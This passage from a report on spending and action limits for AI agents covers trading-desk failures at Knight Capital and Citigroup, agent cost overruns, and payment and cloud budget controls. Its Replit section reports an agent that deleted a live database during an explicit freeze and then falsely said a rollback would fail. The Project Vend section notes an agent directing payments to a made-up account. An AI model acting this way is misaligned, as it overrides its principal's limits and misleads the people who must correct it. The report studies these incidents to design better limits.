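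On a British public holiday, a trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. A tool for preparing such baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the basket directly into the order system. The system had one box for the basket's dollar value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket worth $444 billion, with orders in 349 stocks.

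The trader did check the value before continuing. The field they looked at multiplied the number of units by the index price, which came from an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

The FCA traced what happened to the basket:

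| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader enters the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits on single stocks cancel some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The rest go to the electronic trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| That system refuses some because of closed markets or missing data | 7 | $7 billion |
| The selling algorithm receives the rest | 284 | $189 billion |
| Other controls suspend orders during the selling | 242 | $163 billion |
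| The bank sells shares before the trader cancels | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The regulators' figures differ because the trading system refused seven of the orders, as the table shows. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes $196 billion of orders in the trading system, while the FCA (2024), in its announcement of the fine, gives $189 billion as the amount sent to the algorithm.

The algorithm was supposed to spread the sales over the rest of the day, which slowed the error much as throttling would. At 9:07 the trader checked the morning's business on a risk screen. They expected a positive exposure of about $1.1 billion but saw a negative exposure of $800 million that was growing fast. After several attempts, they cancelled the order at 9:10. The selling had lasted about 14 minutes, and the algorithm had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion.

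Citigroup lost $48 million from the error, and the two fines cost it more, about £62 million. The loss bound in this report's refund example covers only money the agent pays out, so a business in a regulated industry may have to add possible fines to that bound.

### The 711 warnings

Before the first system sent any orders, it showed the trader a window with 711 warnings in a single list. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of them concerned hard limits and the rest soft limits. Only 18 lines were visible at a time. The trader could either override the soft warnings or cancel everything, and neither option required scrolling down. The trader overrode the soft warnings.

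The trader then clicked "OK" in a second window, the final confirmation, which showed the total value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion. That was more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

The order triggered the desk's soft limit of $100 million on the total value of a basket, which the bank called "Wave notional". But the system couldn't calculate the total without the missing data feed, so the warning read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found", and it appeared at the bottom of the list of 711 warnings. One broken feed had disabled both the trader's own check and the warning that should have caught the trader's mistake. Cobo's dollar limit has the same weakness when a token has no market price. When a system can't work out the value of an action, it should refuse the action or pass it to a person.

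Traders had reason to click through such windows. In November 2020, a trader on the same kind of desk closed a price-limit warning that turned out to be correct, and the bank lost a small amount. The trader explained that these warnings appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. An internal audit that year found that the bank wasn't monitoring whether traders overrode soft limits appropriately, either in the order system used in 2022 or in another one. Without such monitoring, managers couldn't tell whether a soft limit ever changed a trader's decision.

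This evidence comes from a few incidents on badly designed screens, so we can't infer from it what share of warnings people ignore. The FCA still thinks that well-designed warnings make traders pause and review an order. A single warning that the basket was thousands of times larger than intended might have made the trader pause. A soft limit that an AI agent can confirm itself is probably weaker than one a trader must confirm, because whatever led the agent to the wrong amount may also lead it to confirm that amount. A person should confirm the action instead, and should see the total, the usual total and little else.

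The people monitoring the market also failed to stop the sale. Within six seconds, the trading system produced 284 alerts about orders above $25 million. The team that normally watched for these alerts was on leave, and the desk covering for it, which usually looked after outside clients, didn't pass them on. When share prices fell, the desk's staff called other trading desks and read the news to find out why, without realising that their own bank was selling.

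Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, got no reply, and followed up four hours later. A business that bases its estimated time to stop on a normal weekday with full staff would underestimate the time needed on a morning like this one.

### What a limit on the whole basket would have changed

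The FCA found that a hard limit on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident, because the system would have cancelled every order before any reached the market. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and in 2022 it was $4 billion. The London desk added the same limit 11 days after the incident.

The $2 billion limit on each stock was too high to restrict the basket's total value effectively. With 349 stocks, it allowed up to $698 billion, more than the trader entered. Citigroup later cut the limit to $250 million, which still allows about $87 billion for the same number of stocks. The lower limit would have cancelled more of the orders, but it still caps only individual transactions.

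However, the New York limit is also loose. At $4 billion, it is 69 times the value of the intended basket, so it would catch the error of May 2022 but not one that made the basket ten times too large. The bank lost about 3.4% of the value of the shares it sold by mistake. At that rate, selling a mistaken basket of $3.9 billion in full would have lost it more than $130 million. This is an inference, and the percentage could be quite different for a sale spread over a whole day. The loss in 2022 was limited to $48 million because someone stopped the sale early, and a $4 billion limit alone would not guarantee an early stop.

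Making the $100 million limit hard would have been safer, but it might have blocked ordinary business. The trader expected an exposure of about $1.1 billion from a single client that morning, so baskets above $100 million were presumably not unusual. The bank could have kept the hard limit at $4 billion and required a second person to approve any basket above $100 million.

Citigroup also had a hard limit based on each stock's normal trading volume. It blocked any order for more than 95% of the shares that normally traded in a day, but only if the order went straight to an exchange. Orders that went through the algorithm had only a soft limit of 30%. The FCA found that the hard limit would have cancelled all the orders in the basket if it had applied to them. This kind of limit catches an order that is far too large for a small company's shares but would be normal for a large company's.

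### Four ways a limit failed

The two cases contain four different failures, and each has a different remedy.

| Failure | Knight Capital | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | No automatic cap on the firm's total position | No hard limit on a basket's total value in London |
| Limit not enforced | $2 million limit with no connection to the router | $100 million soft limit that couldn't calculate the total |
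| Limit too high | None that mattered | $2 billion for each stock |
| Warning overridden or ignored | 97 emails | 711 warnings, then a final confirmation |

**A missing limit** is hard to notice because there is no control to test. Citigroup could have found this one by comparing its London desk with its New York desk. It tested its controls one system at a time, and the Prudential Regulation Authority criticised it for never following a trade through all the systems. A business can look for missing limits by sending an absurd action through a test copy of the whole process to see how far it gets.

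A limit can go unenforced for months without anyone noticing. In January 2021 Citigroup asked its technology team to switch off some risk checks that another system already performed. A software bug also switched off the control against duplicate orders. In May the bank's router began sending about 600 orders a second for one client's trade, and it had sent more than a million before staff cancelled them. The exchange noticed the problem first, because Citigroup's monitors relied on notifications from the control that was off. The shop should therefore regularly attempt a refund that its payment system ought to refuse, and raise an alarm if the refund goes through.

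A limit is also unenforced if the people it restrains can change it. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's traders made about 985 changes to a maximum-value limit in another trading system without the required approval. Only 31 were increases. The traders didn't know they needed approval.

**A limit that is too high** may have been sensible when someone chose it. Citigroup had a control that suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. In March 2020, during the market turmoil at the start of the pandemic, the bank raised that percentage from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it for two years. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders. Both regulators concluded that the bank would have sold less at 5%. A temporary increase should expire on a set date unless somebody renews it.

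The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) says that the bank Merrill Lynch disrupted markets at least 15 times from late 2012 to mid-2014 because its limits were too high to be effective. Finextra's *Merrill Lynch pays $12.5m fine over mini-flash crashes* reports that one limit was 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day, so an order 63 times the normal daily volume could pass. *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a post on the securities enforcement blog SEC Actions, reports that senior managers of the business units had selected many of these thresholds. Senior people can therefore choose poor limits, and they should at least see how each limit compares with ordinary activity.

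When people override a warning, the remedy is either a hard limit or a different person who must approve the override. Lowering the warning's threshold makes the problem worse, because people see more warnings and have more reason to ignore them. Lowering an unconnected limit has no effect, so Knight would still have lost $460 million if its $2 million limit had been lower.

Hard limits can also cause losses. In May 2018 a Citigroup client wanted to move a large shareholding from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the day's closing price. The exchange refused both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million. Staff split the purchase into two parts and sent the first, for 2 million shares. They didn't see that the sale had also been refused until the closing auction was over. Without the sale to offset it, the purchase pushed up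 the price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. When two actions belong together, the system should check them together and allow both or neither. A refund agent can cause the same problem on a smaller scale if it cancels a customer's order and then can't pay the refund.

### What two selected cases cannot show

Both cases are public because the failures were bad enough for regulators to act. Knight's was the first enforcement action under the American market access rule, which requires brokers to control the orders they send to markets. Citigroup's was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator. The regulators were investigating whether each firm had broken the rules, so they listed the controls that would have helped but had no reason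 to count the legitimate orders those controls would have blocked on other days.

Above all, the cases can't show how often limits prevent a loss. If Citigroup's hard limits had cancelled the whole $444 billion basket instead of $248 billion of it, the public would probably never have heard of the error.

Outsiders occasionally learn of such near misses through leaks. *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) describes how Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 in April 2024. Two employees missed the error, and a third caught it 90 minutes after the bank posted the payment. No money left the bank. An internal report seen by the Financial Times listed 10 near misses of at least $1 billion at Citigroup that year and 13 the year before. *Citi's wealth unit reports $6B near miss* (Gillespie, 2025) describes another April case, in which an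 employee pasted an account number into the box for the dollar amount. The bank found the error on the next business day.

These cases show that enormous errors recur even at a bank with many controls, but they are weak evidence that limits work. People discovered the $81 trillion error after the bank had posted it. Citigroup says its preventive controls would have stopped the money from leaving, which is plausible for a sum far larger than the bank itself, but the controls were never tested. Lake defines a near miss as a wrong amount that a bank processes and then recovers, so the count of near misses leaves out payments that a hard limit refused at the start, which are the clearest successes for limits.

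After Knight's failure, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), a study based on interviews with trading firms, brokers, exchanges and their suppliers. IR Impact's *Out-of-control algorithms ‘more common than anticipated,’ says Chicago Fed study* (2012) reports that two thirds of the proprietary trading firms in the study, two of the four clearing brokers and every exchange had experienced at least one errant algorithm. Finextra's *Chicago Fed calls for tighter control of high speed traders* adds that the researchers found no clear pattern in the causes. At one firm, the fix for one runaway algorithm introduced the bug that caused a second.

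The study covered just over 30 interviews, and it counts a firm that had one errant algorithm in ten years the same as a firm that had one every month. Still, if most trading firms had experienced an errant algorithm and very few had come close to bankruptcy, something usually stopped the algorithms while the losses were small. It may have been limits, alert staff or luck. The TRADE's *Fed fears increase in runaway algos* quotes the study's author, Carol Clark, as saying that most of the firms that built their own trading systems applied fewer pre-trade checks to some strategies. They may have done so to compete on speed, a reason that hardly applies to refunds.

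Wrong refunds also differ from these trades in how much of the money is lost. Knight lost only about 7 cents for each dollar of unwanted shares, and Citigroup about 3 cents for each dollar it sold, because shares keep most of their value and a firm can trade them again. A shop that sends a wrong refund to a card may lose the whole amount.

A business can collect the evidence that these cases lack by recording every action its limits block and having someone check a sample. If the shop's $250 cap blocks 50 refunds in a month and 48 of them were correct, the cap mostly creates extra work for staff. If 30 were wrong, the cap has prevented losses that the accounts would not show.

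## Incidents with language-model agents

The evidence about language-model agents is thinner than the regulators' findings on Knight Capital and Citigroup. It comes from bug reports, news stories and operators' own accounts, few of which mention what limits applied to the agent. The most systematic source is Khan's catalogue of cases in which agents overran their operators' computing budgets. Well-documented cases involving real orders, transfers or deletions are harder to find.

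### Khan's catalogue of overruns

Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects, including LangChain, AutoGen and CrewAI. Each project had at least 1,000 stars on GitHub and either offered a budget setting or had a report whose title mentioned runaway spending. Khan searched for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept a report if it stated a loss, if it described how the failure happened, or if the project's maintainers acknowledged the problem.

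By April 2026 the catalogue had 110 entries. Khan classes 63 of them as confirmed overruns, in which a user reported the symptoms and sometimes the cost. In another 28, a maintainer conceded that the software had no working spending limit. Fourteen were requests for such a limit with no reported overrun, and five were borderline.

A second person, who hadn't seen Khan's labels, sorted the entries again into four types: bugs that the maintainers had fixed, bugs they hadn't fixed, statements by maintainers, and feature requests. The two raters agreed on 89% of their ratings. Some agreement arises by chance, so Khan reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

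κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Two people who assigned the four types at random, in the proportions found here, would agree about 35% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.894 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or about 0.84. Khan's exact figure is 0.837, which is high for this kind of judgement.

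It doesn't directly support the number 63, though, because the second rater didn't score the division into 63, 28, 14 and 5. That division is Khan's own grouping and is different from the four types. The raters also had the most trouble telling an unfixed bug from a feature request, since a user who asks "Can we control X?" may mean either. Another researcher could easily count a few more or fewer confirmed overruns.

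Khan sorted all 110 entries, not just the confirmed ones, by why the costs ran over. Retry loops were the most common cause, with 27 entries, followed by difficulty seeing what the agent was spending, with 22. Thirteen entries came from conversations that kept growing, so that each call to the model cost more than the last, and another 13 concerned stored data. In 12, the software had no spending cap. Khan calls this classification exploratory, and agreement on it was low (a kappa of only 0.44), so the order of the first two causes could change if somebody else sorted the entries.

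Khan's own simulation showed that a spending cap fails when usage is under-reported, so the 22 entries about invisible costs are a problem for anyone who relies on a cap. The result contradicts Khan's argument that a cap limits the damage whatever the mechanism.

A few entries concern limits that already existed. The Mastra project had a token limiter that didn't run on each pass through the agent's loop, a small-scale version of Knight's unconnected limit. An example in Pydantic AI's documentation failed because it hit the software's default token limit. Another entry describes a single model call of up to 2 million tokens, which a limit on the number of calls would count as only one call.

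### Two bills

One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days when the software went into a loop in *compaction*, the step that summarises a long conversation to make room for more. Khan says the developers fixed the bug two days after the report. The catalogue's other Claude Code entry refers to at least ten more reports like it between August and December 2025.

The $235 bill averaged $59 a day over four days, which is hard to notice because a heavy user of a coding agent might spend that much on purpose. A daily cap of $20 would have limited the bill to about $80, but it might have interrupted ordinary work. At the average pace, a monthly cap of $100 would have stopped the agent on the second day if the user had spent nothing earlier that month. These are inferences from the total, and some of the $235 may have paid for useful work.

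The largest bill in the catalogue is about $2,150, again from a single user. Khan writes that loops can run up thousands of dollars, but this one case accounts for most of the money in the catalogue. A $200 prepaid account would have cut the loss by about 90%, provided automatic top-ups were off. Losing $2,150 would be only a nuisance for most businesses, but the same loop could do much more harm if it issued a refund on each pass.

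### Why the catalogue can't give a rate

Khan chose projects partly because their trackers mentioned overspending, so a search was nearly certain to find overspending there. Statisticians call this selecting on the dependent variable. Sixty-three overruns would be alarming among a thousand users but negligible among ten million. To calculate a rate, Khan would need to know how many agents ran in total, including those that finished without trouble, which people don't report in bug trackers.

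For the same reason, the numbers by year don't show that the problem is getting worse. The catalogue has 18 entries from 2023, 25 from 2024, 52 from 2025 and 15 from the first months of 2026, but many more people were using agents by 2025.

The catalogue does show that different developers made similar mistakes in all four years, and that one round of fixes didn't end them. As a check, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without filtering them for cost problems and found reports that seemed to qualify in 12. That is reassuring about the choice of projects, but Khan coded these reports alone and had read only the title and first comment of most that qualified. A popular project with thousands of users is also likely to have at least one such report even if overruns are rare.

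Khan found no case in which anything prevented an overrun before at least one user had paid for it. This is weak evidence that existing limits fail, because a user whose cap stops a loop at $5 has little reason to report a bug. The sample would therefore look much the same if limits usually worked. The finding is more useful for understanding repairs. Maintainers often fixed a bug within a day or two, but they could start only once somebody had reported it, so a business that waits for the software to improve may have to pay for the overrun that reveals the bug.

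### Project Vend

Four cases from 2025 and 2026 involve actions in the world rather than computing bills. They are public because they were funny or embarrassing, so they too cannot be used to estimate how often such incidents happen. None of the operators tested a different limit afterwards, so the judgements here about which limit would have helped are inferences from what happened.

Anthropic published part of the instructions for the first *Project Vend* shop, and two lines in them look like action limits. Anthropic told the agent in one line that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and in the other that the stockroom held about 30 of each product and orders shouldn't greatly exceed this. Both lines were only text in the prompt. Anthropic mentions no limit on discounts or on how low the agent could set a price, and the agent could change the checkout prices itself.

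The agent lost money in several ways, a small amount at a time. The shop's value fell most sharply when the agent bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. A cap on payments would not have caught these losses, because the shop makes no payment when it sells too cheaply. The table shows which errors some other limit could have caught. Its last row comes from the second trial.

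| What the agent did | Limit that would have helped |
|---|---|
| Sold metal cubes below cost | A minimum price equal to the cost |
| Gave away goods, from crisps to a tungsten cube | A weekly cap on gifts, counted at cost |
| Told customers to pay into an account it had made up | None |
| Passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 | None |
| Was ready to agree to buy onions at a fixed price | A cap on the most the contract could lose |

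With the minimum price, the shop would have lost money only on cubes it failed to sell. A shop that wants to allow some discounts below cost could count them toward the same weekly cap as gifts. If that cap were $50, discounts and gifts together could have cost at most $300 in a month-long trial, since a month can include parts of six calendar weeks.

The checkout can enforce a minimum price only if it has a record of what each item cost. In the first trial, the agent often quoted prices without looking up the item's cost. For the second, Anthropic added the purchase price to the inventory system and told the agent to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The agent quoted higher prices and longer waits, and the shop began to make money. How much these changes contributed is unclear, because Anthropic also used newer models and its staff had grown tired of asking for discounts.

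The made-up payment account needs a different remedy, because the customers' money never reached the shop and no counter on the shop's side would have recorded it. If the checkout supplies the payment details, the agent has no reason to write them.

The onion contract came closest to causing a loss that was large relative to its stated value. An engineer proposed fixing a price in the autumn or winter for onions to be bought in January, and the agent acting as CEO suggested 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260. Under the contract, the shop would pay the difference if the market price was higher. At $2 a pound it would have owed $540, and its potential loss had no ceiling. A $300 cap on contract value would have allowed the deal. A staff member stopped it by pointing out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures, a problem that no limit on amounts could have detected.

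### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the shop, opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026 and put an agent built on Google's Gemini in charge of most of the business, including hiring and stock. AP (2026) reports that by May the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 left. Willison (2026) quotes the company's list of the agent's odd purchases, which included 120 eggs for a café with no stove, 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones, 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves.

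Neither account mentions a limit on orders. The agent could not have spent more than the café's remaining money, but spending all of it would have closed the business.

A dollar cap wouldn't have caught most of these orders, because napkins and eggs are cheap. A quantity limit might have caught the gloves. It's less clear whether it would have caught the napkins, since 6,000 would last a café with 100 customers a day about two months at one napkin each. An order of 120 eggs is reasonable for a café that can cook them, and limits on value or frequency can't account for whether the café has a stove.

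In its first week, the café also had no sales history to base sensible quantities on. It could have limited the agent to the smallest pack of anything it had never ordered before. The café would still have bought some useless eggs, perhaps a dozen, and a barista would have pointed out the problem before the next order.

### Lobstar Wilde

In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger about $300 in cryptocurrency but sent roughly $450,000. Its operator, Nik Pash, describes the incident in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. He had given the agent a wallet with $50,000, a Twitter account and permission to trade. Strangers then created a coin named after the agent and put 5% of the supply, about 52 million coins, in its wallet. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the coin and giving it to people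 who begged on Twitter.

The software produced a tool name longer than the model provider's 200-character limit. The provider rejected every later request in that session, so Pash had to start a new session. The agent read old transcripts and resumed its habit of giving money away, but it had lost the information that the wallet already held 52 million coins. When the next person asked for help, it bought about $300 worth of coins, checked the balance, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent it all.

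Pash mentions no limit on transfers. *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, a report on the cryptocurrency news site SolanaFloor, says that he had put less effort into guardrails than into giving the agent desires and autonomy. The only limit seems to have been the agent's balance. Pash set it at $50,000, but deposits from strangers raised it to several times that. A business that uses a balance as its cumulative cap should therefore move incoming money to an account the agent can't reach.

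A hard cap of $500 per transfer would have blocked this transfer, which was about 1,500 times the intended amount, and still allowed the agent's usual gifts. The agent might then have tried again with smaller transfers. An additional daily cap of $2,000 would have limited what it could give away that day, provided the wallet tracked the total. A total kept in the agent's conversation would have restarted from zero in the new session. A rate limit would not have prevented the loss, because all of it came from one transfer.

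Applying the cap would have required a price for a coin that was only days old. SolanaFloor values the transfer at $441,000, but the recipient sold the coins within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers. The lower figure is a better estimate of what Pash could have got for them. Both figures are far above $500, so even an inaccurate price would have been good enough for the cap to work.

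Blockchain records confirm the sale of the coins, but Pash is the only source for the explanation of the transfer. The wallet earned a fee on every trade in the coin, and by the end of the weekend the publicity had helped bring its balance to more than $300,000. According to SolanaFloor, some traders wondered whether the mistake was a stunt. If it was, a cap that Pash could raise by himself would not have prevented it.

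### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a company whose software builds programs from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to the live system, and had told the agent not to proceed without his approval.

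The freeze was in effect a limit of zero changes, but it was evidently an instruction to the agent rather than a block on the database, so the agent could still delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent's explanation, that it had panicked when a query came back empty, is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that is false.

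Neither a dollar cap nor a rate limit would have helped, because deleting the records cost nothing and the agent said it did the damage in seconds. A limit on deleted records could have helped if the database itself had enforced it. With a limit of 50 records a day, a database that counted the affected records before running each command would have refused a command to delete them all. An agent that deleted records one at a time would have been stopped after 50 of roughly 2,400.

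During a freeze, however, the right number is zero, and the surest way to enforce it is to give the agent no permission to change the live database. Replit's main remedy had a similar effect. It automatically separated the development database from the live one, so that an agent could make mistakes on a copy. Masad also announced a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss. A business that wants an agent to update live records can't use either remedy for that work and would still need the count.

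Lemkin got his data back, so he mostly lost time and trust in the product. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reports that Masad offered him a refund and said that users could restore a backup with one click. But during the incident the agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, and he recovered the data only because he tried anyway. Whoever is responsible for a database should practise restoring it before an agent gets access, and should not rely on the agent to say whether recovery is possible.

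## Limits in payment and cloud platforms today

The operators of the shop, the café, the wallet and the database seem to have limited their agents mostly through instructions or whatever balance the agent had. By autumn 2026 a business could buy limits enforced outside the agent. Payment firms offer limits on the money an agent spends, and cloud companies offer limits on the cost of running it.

Most public information about these products comes from their makers' documentation. It describes what limits an operator can set and where the check happens, but not how operators configure the limits or what losses they avoid.

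### One purchase from start to finish

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard that lets an agent buy things with a person's card or another payment method. It relies on *mandates*, digitally signed statements of what the agent may do. Version 0.2 added purchases with nobody present. Google's example is an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes a sample purchase of $199 from a demonstration shop, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out who must check what. Together they give this sequence:

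1. The agent drafts the limits, and the user approves them on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls. The result is an *open* mandate. In the sample, it allows up to $200 at one named shop and expires after an hour.
2. The agent fills a basket and the shop signs it. The agent then uses its own key to sign a *closed* mandate for this basket, worth $199.
3. The agent sends both mandates to the *credential provider*, the company that supplies the user's payment details. The provider compares the $199 with the $200 cap and checks any cumulative cap and any limit on frequency. If everything fits, it gives the agent a payment credential.
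4. The agent passes the credential to the shop with a separate mandate for the goods. The shop checks that the basket matches what the user authorised.
5. The shop's payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this basket and sends the payment to the card issuer, which can still decline it.

Ordinary code must perform the checks in steps 3 to 5, even at a company that otherwise uses a language model to handle requests. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* adds that a shop unsure what the user wants can require the user to return to confirm.

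A $201 basket would fail at step 3. The agent would receive a receipt with the status "Error", an error code and a readable description, but no payment credential. It could then remove an item and try again. If the mandate allows repeat purchases, the agent could also split the basket in two, so the user also needs a cumulative cap.

### Budgets for repeat purchases

AP2 calls its cumulative cap on all purchases under one mandate a *budget*. A separate setting, *agent recurrence*, controls how often the agent may use the mandate and can include a maximum number of uses. If the user in the sample added a $1,000 budget, the agent could make five purchases of $199, and the credential provider would have to refuse the sixth. Those five purchases would take at least four months with monthly recurrence, but the agent could make them all within a minute if recurrence were set to "on demand". The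 protocol has no setting between on demand and daily, so it can't express a rate limit like the shop's 60 refunds an hour.

The provider adds each amount to the total when it approves the purchase, so the total includes payments that haven't reached the shop yet. The budget rule doesn't restore the amount if the shop later cancels the sale, which is inconvenient but safe.

To prevent overlapping purchases, AP2 forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one. Zheng and colleagues count this kind of rule as a safeguard, but it works only if the agent obeys it, and the agent may be faulty. The credential provider therefore still has to check and update its total in one step. Read literally, the rule also forbids a second purchase after a successful first one, even though repeat purchases are what a recurrence limit is meant to govern,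 so developers need to settle what the rule means before they rely on it.

AP2 is also unclear about units. It defines the per-transaction cap in cents, so 20000 means $200, but the example beside the definition is 100.50, which isn't a whole number of cents. The definition of the budget doesn't specify a unit, and its example is 1000.00. An operator who enters 100000 to mean $1,000 in cents would create a $100,000 budget if the provider's software treats the number as dollars, much as Citigroup's trader entered a plausible number in the wrong unit. A test purchase slightly above the intended budget would reveal the mistake.

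A signed budget also has no effect unless the provider's software enforces it. Farigate, a small vendor, makes a product that verifies AP2 mandates. According to its documentation, the product records budgets and recurrence limits as evidence but doesn't yet enforce them. One vendor's product doesn't show how common this gap is, but budgets are harder to enforce than per-transaction caps because they require a reliable record of all earlier purchases, not just the current one.

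The agent may also be able to shop without a mandate. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a companion standard for online shopping, bars a shop from completing a checkout without one, but only if the shop and the agent's platform both support the AP2 extension. An agent with a saved card number could use it at a shop that doesn't support the extension.

These details may change. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. A FIDO group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is using AP2 as a starting point for new specifications. Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* reports that EMVCo, the body behind the chip-card standards, has published its own framework for agents' card payments and asked for comments by 30 September.

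### Cards and wallets

A *virtual card* is a card number without a physical card, which a company can issue for one purpose with its own limits. The card issuer enforces those limits by approving or declining each payment when the seller requests it. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) reports that financial technology firms are building cards for agents that authorize anything from a single transaction to a recurring budget. A single-transaction card suits an agent buying one thing, because a second purchase fails whatever its price. The agent may learn only that the issuer declined the card, which is less information than an AP2 receipt provides.

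A company's permission to buy can include conditions that a card limit doesn't enforce. In an example from PYMNTS, a company approves a renewal with a named supplier, but the agent finds a cheaper quote from another seller. The new purchase is well under the limit, but nobody approved that seller. An AP2 mandate can prevent this by listing the permitted sellers. PYMNTS also cites a survey in which 57% of chief financial officers required two approvals or a confirming phone call for outgoing payments. A company with that rule has to set the amount below which a card limit can replace the second approval.

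Fireblocks offers an agent that pays for online resources through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for each request. The agent doesn't hold the keys to the company's wallet and has to ask Fireblocks to sign each payment. Its code contains no spending limit. An operator could mistake its balance check for one, but the check only stops the agent from promising money that the wallet doesn't hold. According to the documentation, "a funded vault pays whatever the merchant quotes" unless a policy rule prevents it.

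Fireblocks suggests policy rules that cap each small automated payment at about one digital dollar, limit the hourly or daily total, restrict payments to a list of permitted recipients and require a person to approve larger amounts on a phone. Fireblocks refuses to sign a payment that exceeds the cap, so no money moves.

Fireblocks also recommends topping up the wallet on a schedule, so the balance limits spending only until the next top-up. If a company refills the wallet every midnight, it has the same weakness over a weekend as the shop's daily cap. The company could instead have a person approve the top-up whenever the agent has spent more than usual.

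A payment leaves the wallet only after the seller's payment service settles it, so two payments can pass the balance check before either reduces the balance. The second payment should fail if the wallet is empty by then, but a top-up in between could let it through.

### Alerts and enforced limits on running cost

An alert notifies somebody that spending has reached a set level, while an enforced limit refuses the next request. An alert can help somebody stop the agent sooner, but it doesn't cap the loss, because the agent keeps spending until somebody reads the message and acts. AWS recommends budgets that the system checks before each call, "not alerts after the fact".

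AWS suggests three such budgets. A limit on each cycle of the agent's reasoning catches a loop, a limit on each task catches a single request that has grown too large, and a daily limit catches sustained heavy use. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the AWS product for running agents, applies rules at a gateway outside the agent, so a manipulated prompt can't switch them off. AgentCore's rate limits cover requests, tokens and connection time. A daily budget also needs a running total of what the agent has spent. The AWS guidance doesn't explain which component keeps that total, so an operator would need to find out before relying on the budget.

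AWS also recommends a cost review before a company gives an agent a more expensive model or new tools. Without this review, a limit on the number of calls may allow a much larger bill, as in Khan's tests with different models.

Cloudflare's *Control AI costs with spend limits* (2026) gives example budgets for the company's gateway: $200 a day for each user, $50 a day for each user on one model, and $10,000 a day for all users together. If more than 50 users tried to spend their full $200, they would reach the shared limit first.

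The gateway checks all the rules that apply before it forwards a request. If any budget has run out, it returns error code 429, "Too Many Requests". Like LiteLLM in Khan's tests, the gateway records a request's cost only afterwards, and Cloudflare warns that a burst of requests can exceed the limit.

A company can also give each agent its own budget. The gateway identifies agents by a label, such as an agent number, that the company's software attaches to each request. Every new label gets a new budget, so an agent that can write its own label can give itself another budget. The gateway attaches a user ID itself for people who log in through Cloudflare's access service, but not for service tokens, the credentials that software uses to log in. A company should therefore add a shared limit that ignores labels.

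Cloudflare applies spend limits only to models whose prices it knows, so the budget does not cover calls to other models. Cobo's dollar cap similarly does not cover digital tokens without a market price. A company can close the gap in Cloudflare's limits by blocking models whose prices Cloudflare doesn't know.

By default, the gateway refuses further requests until the budget renews. An operator can instead set it to send them to a cheaper model, which Cloudflare recommends so that a hard cap doesn't interrupt engineers' work. An agent stuck in a loop will then keep running at a lower price, and the total bill is still unlimited unless another rule covers the cheaper model. A weaker model might also make more mistakes with customers' money, so an agent that issues refunds should stop when its budget runs out.

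Cloudflare introduced spend limits in June 2026 while it was still working on alerts for exhausted budgets. A limit without an alert stops the spending, but staff may not find out why the agent has stopped responding until customers complain.

Zuplo (2026), which makes a similar gateway, lets a company set limits for each application, each team and the whole gateway. A developer can disable an application's own rules, but the team and gateway limits still apply. When the gateway refuses a request, it gives the level, type and period of the limit, so the agent can tell a daily limit that will renew overnight from a monthly one that a person needs to look at.

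Model providers can also limit their customers' use. A provider knows exactly what it charges, while Cloudflare calls its cost figures a best-effort estimate and refers customers to the provider's dashboard for the true amount. But a provider can't see what the agent spends elsewhere. A business that uses several providers can set the main limit at a gateway and a somewhat higher one at each provider, in case the gateway's figures are wrong or an agent bypasses the gateway. A setting called a "budget" may stop requests or only send an email, and the surest way to find out is to exceed a budget of a few dollars on a test account.

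### PayPal's gateway

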